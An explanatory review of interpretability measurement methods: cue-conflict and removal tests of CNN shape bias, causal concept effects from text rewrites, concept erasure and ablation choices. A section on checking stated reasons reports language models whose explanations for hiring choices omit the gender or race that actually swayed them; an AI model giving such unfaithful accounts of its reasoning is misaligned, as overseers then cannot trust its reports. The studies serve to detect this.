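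Their test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of written names. The scores below are accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

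| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Newer training raised the ResNet50's score in the hardest condition from 28% to 62%, but EfficientNet, also trained with a modern recipe, kept only 24%. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, matched people most closely.

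The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that CNNs use local textures in place of *global* shape, and this fits fairly well with the finding that a network keeps 83% of its accuracy when photographs are cut into nine pieces and shuffled. Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. The 2018 study counts a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. Neither study supports the idea that the architecture has a fixed bias. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50s on aerial photographs, and these lost a good deal of accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, as one might expect of networks that have to distinguish fields from housing.

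### Is the removal test fair?

For the removal test, Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and a network that starts out very confident can lose some evidence without changing its answer. In a larger test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average score was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The drop from removing texture was therefore 38%, almost double the 20% in the first test. The larger test also requires finer distinctions, such as between dog breeds, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole increase. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

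Shuffling a photograph also creates hard seams between the pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have, and ResNet50 might be failing because of them. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the standard ResNet50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling cut it to 0.07, so nearly half of the damage appeared without any shuffling. The seams do interrupt some real contours, so this half is not purely an artefact. ConvNeXtV2 was affected much less, scoring 0.91 with seams and 0.35 with shuffling. These results still support the conclusion that local structure matters, but the standard ResNet50's 28% probably overstates how much.

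The most serious problem is that the test does not remove texture and shape equally. Burgert and colleagues found that, at settings close to those in the main test, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the removals on a common scale. They described every image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and asked how well these still separated the 16 categories:

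separability = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − (separability of altered images / separability of originals)

They then compared texture removal and shape removal at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy when texture was removed than when shape was, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed the perturbations. They removed texture with Gaussian blur and replaced shuffling with a distortion that bends the image smoothly and leaves no seams. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to the blur even at one fixed pair of settings, without matching for damage. ResNet50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the new perturbations rather than the common scale.

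Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it softens edges as well as surfaces. In the 2018 study, the ResNet50 trained on repainted images, which had a shape bias of 81%, coped better than the ordinary one with almost every distortion but worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues thought its reliance on sharp edges might be one reason. If blur hurts a shape-based network more than a texture-based one, a large drop in performance under blur is weak evidence of reliance on texture. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the perturbations, models and handcrafted features they used.

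### Showing each cue by itself

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and CNNs could recognise the cues in the original cue-conflict images. Human participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. CNNs choosing among all their labels gave the shape class on 4% of the images and the texture class on 21%. When neither cue is easy to recognise, a preference for one may partly reflect which cue style transfer degraded less. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

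The restricted label set hides this weakness. Suppose a network shown a cat ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third. If the test allows only cat and dog, the network is marked correct. The restriction raised the CNNs' scores from 4% and 21% to 20% and 30%.

Kim and colleagues also object that the ratio hides how much a network recognises. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right and so recognises ten times as much. The same problem appears in Wolff and Wolff's results, where shrinking the objects from half size to quarter size raised the shape bias slightly, from 88% to 89%, while the share of images that ResNet50 named by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

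Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue per image. Shape images are white contours on black, with the background removed. Texture images consist of patches cut from inside an object and rearranged so that no outline remains. There are 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that people recognise mostly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mostly by texture, such as strawberries. The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its labels:

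sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct class)

A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct answer first, ½ if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Averaging the scores separately for the shape images and the texture images gives two sensitivities, so a network can be high on both or low on both.

On these images, people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while the CNNs averaged 46% and 63%. ResNet50 was almost equally sensitive to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), although its cue-conflict score in 2018 had been 22% shape to 78% texture. Other CNNs were more sensitive to one than the other. VGG-11, an older design, scored 0.452 for shape and 0.736 for texture, while the deeper ResNet101 scored 0.659 for shape and 0.530 for texture. The CNN restricted to 9 × 9 patches scored 0.052 for shape and 0.719 for texture, which is reassuring because a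 network can't recognise an outline from such small patches.

The two tests disagree most sharply about adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Heavy adversarial training raised one ResNet50's cue-conflict shape bias from 22% to about 74%, but lowered its sensitivity to shape in REFINED-BIAS from 0.563 to 0.429. Its sensitivity to texture also fell. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence against the cue-conflict test, but they assumed that adversarial training would favour neither cue. A network could rely more on shape in photographs while getting worse at recognising white contours on black.

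REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. The 2018 study had avoided outline drawings because they are unfamiliar to CNNs, and Kim and colleagues reduce that problem without removing it. They also take their shapes and textures from different classes, comparing hourglass contours with strawberry skin, for example. ResNet50's near-even scores could therefore mean that it uses the two cues equally, or only that the two sets of images are about equally hard for it. The results also depend on which classes are chosen. The test detected all four kinds of training that ought to increase the preference for shape, but it detected none of them when Kim and colleagues used classes with less distinctive shapes and textures.

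Kim and colleagues also criticise the removal test, saying that it does not fully account for fine texture and still depends on ratios. The first point has some merit, because the bilateral filter leaves a lot of texture behind. The second is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate score for each cue and divide only by the network's accuracy on intact images. Kim and colleagues add that the removal test did not show the expected rise in shape preference, even in networks whose training explicitly rewarded shape. But the test was designed to measure how much accuracy a network loses without a cue, and a network's preference between two cues can change without the network relying more on either.

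### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A very simple classifier shows how these measurements can come apart. Suppose it gives each category a score:

score = 2 × (shape matches) + 3 × (texture matches)

Each match is 1 or 0, and the classifier names a category only if its score reaches a threshold. For a cat shape with elephant texture, "cat" scores 2 and "elephant" scores 3, so a cue-conflict test that compares only those two categories always records a texture answer. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 5, which falls to 3 after removing only the shape and to 2 after removing only the texture.

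| Threshold | Cue conflict, two labels allowed | Cat without shape | Cat without texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Texture | Recognised | Recognised |
| 3 | Texture | Recognised | Missed |
| 5 | Texture | Missed | Missed |

The shape bias is zero in every row, yet the first classifier works with either cue alone, the second needs only texture, and the third needs both. A cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the cue the classifier follows when the two disagree. A removal test measures reliance, which is how much performance drops when a cue is missing. With only two cues, removing one isolates the other, so the removal test also measures sensitivity, which is how well the classifier recognises a cue by itself. In a photograph, reliance and sensitivity differ because smoothing away the texture leaves colour and background in place, while REFINED-BIAS removes those too.

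The standard ResNet50 prefers texture when a texture fills the frame and contradicts the shape. The evidence that it relies on texture in ordinary photographs is much weaker, and depends on whether the researcher smooths, blurs, shuffles or bends the image. Style transfer did not create the preference, but it produced test images that probably gave texture an advantage.

Cue-conflict tests and tests that remove a cue can also agree. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that rely on a simple cue to do well on familiar data, and fail both when the cue conflicts with the right answer and when it is missing. Recent papers differ in how carefully they word such results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a shift towards shape on cue-conflict images as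 a reduction in texture reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift but calls it a change of preference, citing Burgert and colleagues, and adds a patch-shuffling test to complement the cue-conflict test.

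## What does changing one concept in a text, or erasing it inside the model, measure?

A concept, such as a job applicant's gender or the mood of a review, may be spread over a whole text. To test whether a model's answer depends on a concept, a researcher can rewrite the text to change the concept, or keep the text and erase the concept from the model's activations. The two methods don't always give the same result, and there is more than one sensible way to rewrite a text.

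### The causal concept effect

Suppose a model reads a CV and outputs the probability that the applicant deserves an interview. For a single CV, the effect of a concept is the difference it makes to that output:

individual effect = output on this CV with the concept changed − output on this CV as written

Averaging over many texts gives the causal concept effect (CaCE), which Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write as

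CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here X is the text, f(X) is the model's output, and E is the average over texts. The concept C changes from the value c to c′. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the concept instead of selecting texts that already have it. CVs that mention a doctorate may also be better written, so comparing them with other CVs would mix the effect of the degree with the effect of the writing.

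The individual version (ICaCE) starts from one text, x, and keeps its background fixed:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), same background] − f(x)

The background is whatever the concepts themselves do not determine, such as the applicant's trade, writing style and luck.

### What should change along with the concept?

Suppose a model scores applicants by a simple rule:

score = 2 × education + experience

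Suppose also that experience rises one for one with education, because better-educated applicants get hired sooner. A researcher raises one applicant's education by one level.

A minimal edit changes only the education line, and the score rises by 2. Swapping one landmark for another in a prompt, as in the Louvre example, is the simplest kind of minimal edit. A structural counterfactual changes education and whatever education affects, so experience also rises by 1 and the score rises by 3. Constructing a structural counterfactual requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which concepts influence which.

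Both numbers are correct. An applicant deciding whether to reword the education line needs the 2, and one wondering what the model's output would have been after another year at university needs the 3. The choice of counterfactual matters most when the output depends on a concept only through its consequences. Suppose gender influences education in the applicant pool and the model uses only education. A minimal edit of gender then has no effect on the output, while a structural counterfactual has one because it also changes education.

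Structural counterfactuals resemble the conditional removal used in some saliency studies, but they carry changes only from cause to effect. In the example, raising experience by 1 has a structural effect of 1, because experience does not cause education. But if experience and education always move together, applicants with one more unit of experience score 3 points higher on average.

### How an edit goes wrong

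Language models now do most of the rewriting, and they tend to change more than the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel. The first letter should hardly affect a reward model's score, so the correct estimate of its effect was near zero.

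When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change whether they started with a vowel, it also corrected the typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the text a second time, so that it starts with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

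The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and contribute additively to the score. A rewriter that lengthens reviews when making them positive and shortens them when making them negative would break the first condition, and we would mistake the effect of length for an effect of mood.

Even a small edit can read unnaturally. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests models for biases missing from their stated reasoning. It changes gender in CVs partly by swapping names and pronouns and partly by adding words, as in "male Director of Information Technology". Few real CVs contain such a phrase, so a model might react to its oddness rather than to the gender. Changing only the name avoids this, but a model's ranking may shift when any name changes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) therefore includes a control that replaces one White woman's name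 with another's.

A small edit that looks sensible to people can also miss what determines the model's answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Prompting a model to identify the key evidence first made its edits smaller and more likely to fall on words that human annotators had marked as important, but the edits changed fewer answers. Judging edits by their size and their agreement with the annotators would therefore have favoured the less effective prompt.

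### From CEBaB to LIBERTy

To grade methods that estimate concept effects, researchers need texts for which they know the effect. CEBaB (Abraham et al., 2022) paired restaurant reviews with versions that people had edited to change one of four concepts, such as ambience. Many popular explanation methods did no better on it than a simple baseline that looks up a similar review. Gat et al. (2023) found that counterfactuals written by a language model did best.

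Toker and colleagues object that both the people and the language model were making minimal edits to short texts, so the test may have rewarded the model for editing as people do. In January 2026 they released LIBERTy, a benchmark built on structural counterfactuals. It produces each pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw values for the concepts from a causal graph with explicit equations.
2. Give GPT-4o those values, a persona and a narrative template, and have it write the text with no randomness in its word choice.
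3. Change one concept and recalculate the concepts downstream of it, keeping the same chance terms.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

There are three datasets. In the first, the explained model grades job applicants from personal statements. Gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, certificates and volunteering, and these determine the applicant's quality together with education itself. The central equations, before rounding to whole levels, are:

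education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + chance

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + chance

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + chance

In the second dataset, the model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses. The graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and its concepts include department and seniority. In the third, the model classifies posts written in the style of a medical forum as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The arrows in this graph run from the disease to seven symptoms, and the only arrows between symptoms run from light sensitivity and congestion to headache. The three datasets contain 998, 1,317 and 932 pairs of texts respectively, and a typical text has over 300 words.

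Toker and colleagues do not claim that the equations describe the real world, and a benchmark for explanations doesn't need them to. The texts are a bigger worry, because human annotators found only 85% of the intended concept values in the job applications, so some intended changes may be missing. Some texts also contain unintended changes. In one published pair, only socioeconomic status is meant to change, from low to medium, yet the new statement adds that the applicant has led teams and increased client engagement. LIBERTy counts any resulting change in the model's answer as an effect of status, because it treats GPT-4o as part of the process that turns concepts into text. A reader who wants to know how the model treats poorer applicants would consider that change a side effect of the rewrite.

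### How well do explanation methods predict the effect?

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The explanation methods came from four families. Matching finds similar texts that already have the new concept value and compares the model's outputs. Counterfactual generation uses another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text. Erasure uses LEACE to remove the concept from the activations. Attribution, tested with ConceptShap, uses Shapley values to divide credit among concepts.

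Two measures compare each explanation with the effect in the paired texts. Error distance averages three measures of the gap between the predicted and actual effects, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on an answer's probability. Guessing would score about 0.5, apart from ties. A global version ranks whole concepts by their average importance.

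Toker and colleagues ran erasure only on the medical posts, where a symptom can be absent, and only on the three trained models. The last three columns therefore average their published scores for just those models and posts, so they are comparable.

| Method | Error, all data | Order, all data | Error, medical | Order, medical | Global order, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, task-trained encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
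| Matching, predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Attribution (ConceptShap) | – | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Matching clearly performs best, though its best version had an advantage on one of the models it was used to explain. That version measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the task, and the model is another DeBERTa trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the error from matching by predicted concepts was almost as low, at 0.52.

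The poor result for generated counterfactuals is the opposite of the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's edits following common-sense assumptions instead of the process that generated the data. That may be part of the reason, but generated counterfactuals had their largest error on the medical posts, where changing most symptoms has no downstream effects for an edit to include. Another likely cause is that LIBERTy regenerates the whole text while Gemini edits the existing one, so the reference effect includes changes in wording that a careful edit would avoid. Matching may benefit because the texts it retrieves were also written by GPT-4o.

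The instructions to the editor mattered less. Toker and colleagues say the best of the four prompts was the one that names both the concepts to hold fixed and those that may change, but another prompt had a slightly smaller error in their results, 0.54 against 0.57.

### Are some models insensitive to race and gender?

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in the model's answer probabilities and average the totals over texts. The last row gives the result of the same calculation for the equations that generated the data.

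| | Race, CVs | Gender, CVs | Age, CVs | Race, nurses | Gender, nurses | Age, nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Equations | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

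GPT-4o and Llama mostly react less to demographic concepts than the trained models do. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. The figures only partly support this explanation. GPT-4o reacted to race in the nurse interviews more than any other model did, and more than the equations warrant. Llama's sensitivity to all seven concepts in those interviews was between 0.21 and 0.23, so it was about as sensitive to race as to department or seniority. These are also structural counterfactuals, in which changing an applicant's race can change their education, so GPT-4o's sensitivity of 0.42 to race in the CVs could come largely from education.

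A larger study suggests the opposite about post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models candidate profiles that stated race, gender and disability and varied qualifications separately, so their estimates are closer to the minimal-edit effect. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold. The weights on qualifications also grew, by 235–352%, because the models barely responded to anything in the profile before post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have made these models more responsive to the profiles in general, including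 their demographic details.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Text edits can also test the reasons a model gives for its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of strengths. In 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

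Their general method compares two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The actual effect is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when another language model edits the concept. They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the nursing example, it is about 0.42.
- The implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason.

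The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that understates every influence by the same proportion can still get a perfect score, and looking at individual concepts is also useful. On questions about social bias, Matton and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted the influence of safety measures, which earlier work had not reported. On medical questions, the explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

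The test depends on edits that change one concept at a time. If the editing model also alters the tone, the measured effect includes the effect of that change, and a faithful explanation can look unfaithful. The nursing example is fairly safe because a gender swap changes only a few words.

### Erasing a concept inside the model

Erasure leaves the text alone. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept and finds a direction that separates them. If v is that direction, with length 1, and h is an activation, the simplest erasure is

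erased activation = h − (h · v) × v

The dot product h · v is the activation's position along the direction, so erasure sets that position to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The later layers then run on the edited activation. If the output changes, the model may have been using the concept.

Removing a single direction is often not enough to erase a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until classifiers fail. Mean projection removes one direction for each class, based on the class averages. LEACE calculates the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept. The concept may still survive in a nonlinear pattern after any of these methods, and *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

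### Does erasure remove the concept and nothing else?

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased grammatical information from BERT, an older language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows accuracy (%) after removing the target information, followed by a slash and the accuracy after removing random directions. The original accuracy was 94.1%.

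| Method | Grammatical roles | Fine word classes | Coarse word classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Erasing grammatical roles with INLP lowered BERT's accuracy to 8.7%, but INLP made 779 projections, and the same number of random projections lowered it even further. Mean projection needed only 41, and a similar number of random projections barely lowered accuracy. These results suggest that BERT does use grammatical roles, but much less than the INLP drop would imply. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because erasing grammatical roles lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points with mean projection and only 7.3 with LEACE.

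Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, separately measured completeness, which is how fully an intervention transforms the target concept, and selectivity, which is how little it disturbs another concept. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which BERT must match the verb to "boy" and ignore "keys". They used separately trained classifiers to predict the grammatical number of both nouns from the activations before and after the intervention.

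In the final layer, INLP, which removes a concept, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Canby and colleagues conclude that setting a concept to a new value is far more reliable than removing it.

This seems to contradict the finding that INLP removes too much, probably because the two studies used it at very different strengths. Canby and colleagues' best setting removed only 8 directions, and their classifiers could detect remaining nonlinear traces. They also checked for damage to only one other concept, so their selectivity score could miss damage to others. Canby and colleagues think the low completeness scores may arise partly from how the classifier was trained. A perfect erasure should leave it undecided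 between singular and plural, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither, so it never saw such a state in training. The low scores could then reflect an off-manifold activation as much as leftover information.

### Comparing erasure with text edits

Erasure and text edits can give different results because they test different things. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that erasing a variable tests whether it is necessary, whereas setting it to chosen values tests whether the output moves as predicted. A text edit that turns a mild fever into a strong one is a test of the second kind.

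This may be one reason why erasure predicted LIBERTy's effects so badly. Another is that Toker and colleagues, by their description, fitted LEACE to final-layer activations but applied it at the embedding layer, where the same direction may not represent the same symptom. Their result is therefore weak evidence against erasure in general.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much closer agreement. They swapped names on real CVs to signal race and gender. In simple prompts that warned against bias, the swap made little difference. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The effect of a concept therefore depends on the surrounding text, and its average effect over artificial prompts may not predict its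 effect in real ones. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even on the 63 CVs where the swap changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

Karvonen and Marks then neutralised the race and gender directions in four open models, having found those directions using a separate set of artificial texts. The gaps typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. Erasure also helped them interpret an ambiguous text edit. Listing Howard University instead of Georgetown on a CV suggests a Black applicant, but the two universities may also differ in prestige. Neutralising the race direction shrank the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

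Their intervention did not set the position along each direction to zero. It used the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

edited activation = h − (h · v − midpoint) × v

If one group averages 9 along the direction and the other averages 7, the midpoint is 8, while zero is far from both averages. In early trials, Gemma 2 and Mistral still worked when the value along the direction was set to zero, but Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers. When the value was set to the midpoint instead, the two Gemma 3 models kept working, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

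## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation disagree about the same component?

Ablation results for whole attention heads and MLP blocks can be as sensitive to the replacement value as those for the race and gender directions in Gemma 3. A head may look vital under zero ablation and almost useless under mean ablation, even with the same model, prompts and metric. This happens because later layers respond to the inserted value as well as to the loss of the original one.

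### The formulas

Let A(x) be a component's normal activation on the input x. Let M(x; v) be the model's output on x when we set that activation to v and run the later layers as usual. The normal output is M(x; A(x)), and the ablations differ only in their choice of v.

| Method | Output of the altered model | Information about x in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; 0) | None |
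| Mean ablation | M(x; average of A) | None |
| Random resampling | M(x; A(x′)), with x′ drawn independently of x | None |
| Paired resampling | M(x; A(x̃)), with x̃ an altered copy of x | Some |
| Optimal ablation | M(x; a\*), with a\* the least harmful constant | None |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input x, and partial if it can depend on x. Paired resampling is partial. If x is a sentence about John and Mary at a store, x̃ might be the same sentence with other names, so a head's activation on x̃ may still reflect the store and the grammar. Adding noise to A(x) is also partial, because some of the original value survives.

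Random resampling removes all of a component's information about the original sentence, but it substitutes information about a different sentence, x′. Most of the arguments over the method come from this substituted information.

### An average over which inputs?

"Mean ablation" and "resample ablation" do not specify an experiment until the researcher names the reference data. Four studies of mean ablation on the IOI task or similar ones used four different averages:

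- Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences built from the same template as x. Their replacement therefore depends on the template of x, so strictly speaking it is a partial ablation.
- Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 ordinary IOI sentences, separately for each token position.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averaged over 96 IOI prompts and pooled all the token positions.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averaged over the corrupted prompts of whichever task it was testing.

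Small details in how the mean is computed can preserve information that ablation is meant to remove. IOI sentences vary in length, so if only one sentence has a twentieth token, the mean activation at position 20 is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

"Resample" has two meanings in the literature. Li and Janson use it for an independent draw, while Miller and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* use it for a value from a corrupted version of the prompt. So two papers that report "resample ablation" may describe quite different experiments.

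How much a random draw disrupts the model also depends on the inputs. Li and Janson compared IOI with Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. Greater-Than has a single template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years. IOI has many templates, and a position that holds a name in one sentence may hold a verb in another. When they tested circuits on the two tasks, random resampling did relatively little harm on Greater-Than and much more on IOI.

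Paired resampling avoids this problem if the two prompts line up word for word, which isn't always possible. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city" moves every later word by one place, so the activation for "a" replaces the one for "city".

### Two small models that reverse the order

Neither averaging nor resampling is always the gentler method. Suppose a component outputs a, which is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the model computes

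output = (a − 5)²

The output is always 1, because 4 and 6 are equally far from 5. The component makes no difference in ordinary use.

| Replacement for a | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Zero | 25 |
| Mean (5) | 0 |
| Random resampling (4 or 6) | 1 |

Zero ablation makes the component look very important, and mean ablation also changes the output. Only resample ablation leaves the output unchanged, because it inserts values that the component actually takes.

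In the second model, a signal s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two components each carry a copy of it, and the model computes the squared difference:

output = (first copy − second copy)²

Suppose a model holds two copies of a value s, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and outputs the square of their difference. The copies always agree, so the output is always 0. Replacing the first copy with its mean, which is 0, gives (0 − s)² = 1. Resampling the first copy gives 0 when the draw matches the second copy and 4 when it doesn't, for an average of 2, which is twice the increase from mean ablation.

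In the first model, mean ablation can mislead because it gives the component a value it never normally takes. In the second, the component's value has to be consistent with another part of the network. A randomly drawn value is inconsistent with that part half of the time, while the mean is halfway between the two possible values. Real components can have both properties.

### A head that always adds 100

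Zero and mean ablation disagree most obviously about a component whose average is far from zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into two parts:

head output = average over the reference data + deviation on this input

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the deviation from it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. The head provides no information about the input, but later layers may have adapted to that 100, so zeroing the head could wreck the model, while mean ablation would change nothing.

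In that paper's small transformer, mean ablation of the first-layer heads doubled the mean squared error, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads depend little on their input.

The constant part of a component's output can still be worth testing. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, as when an engineer prunes them to save computation. The mean-ablation variants it tried first often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads to be present, not as a faithful measurement of what they do.

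### The same ablation is a different dose for each input

An ablation can also vary in strength from one input to the next. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave language models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict. In four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. For such a neuron, the strength of any replacement comes to

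dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (original − midpoint)

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's activations on the true and false statements. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets it to the activation from the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, so the midpoint is 8. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 8) / (10 − 8) = −4, far past the −1 that would match the false statement. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 8) / (6 − 8) = +4, which quadruples the signal already there. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes both statements towards "false" rather than making it neutral between them.

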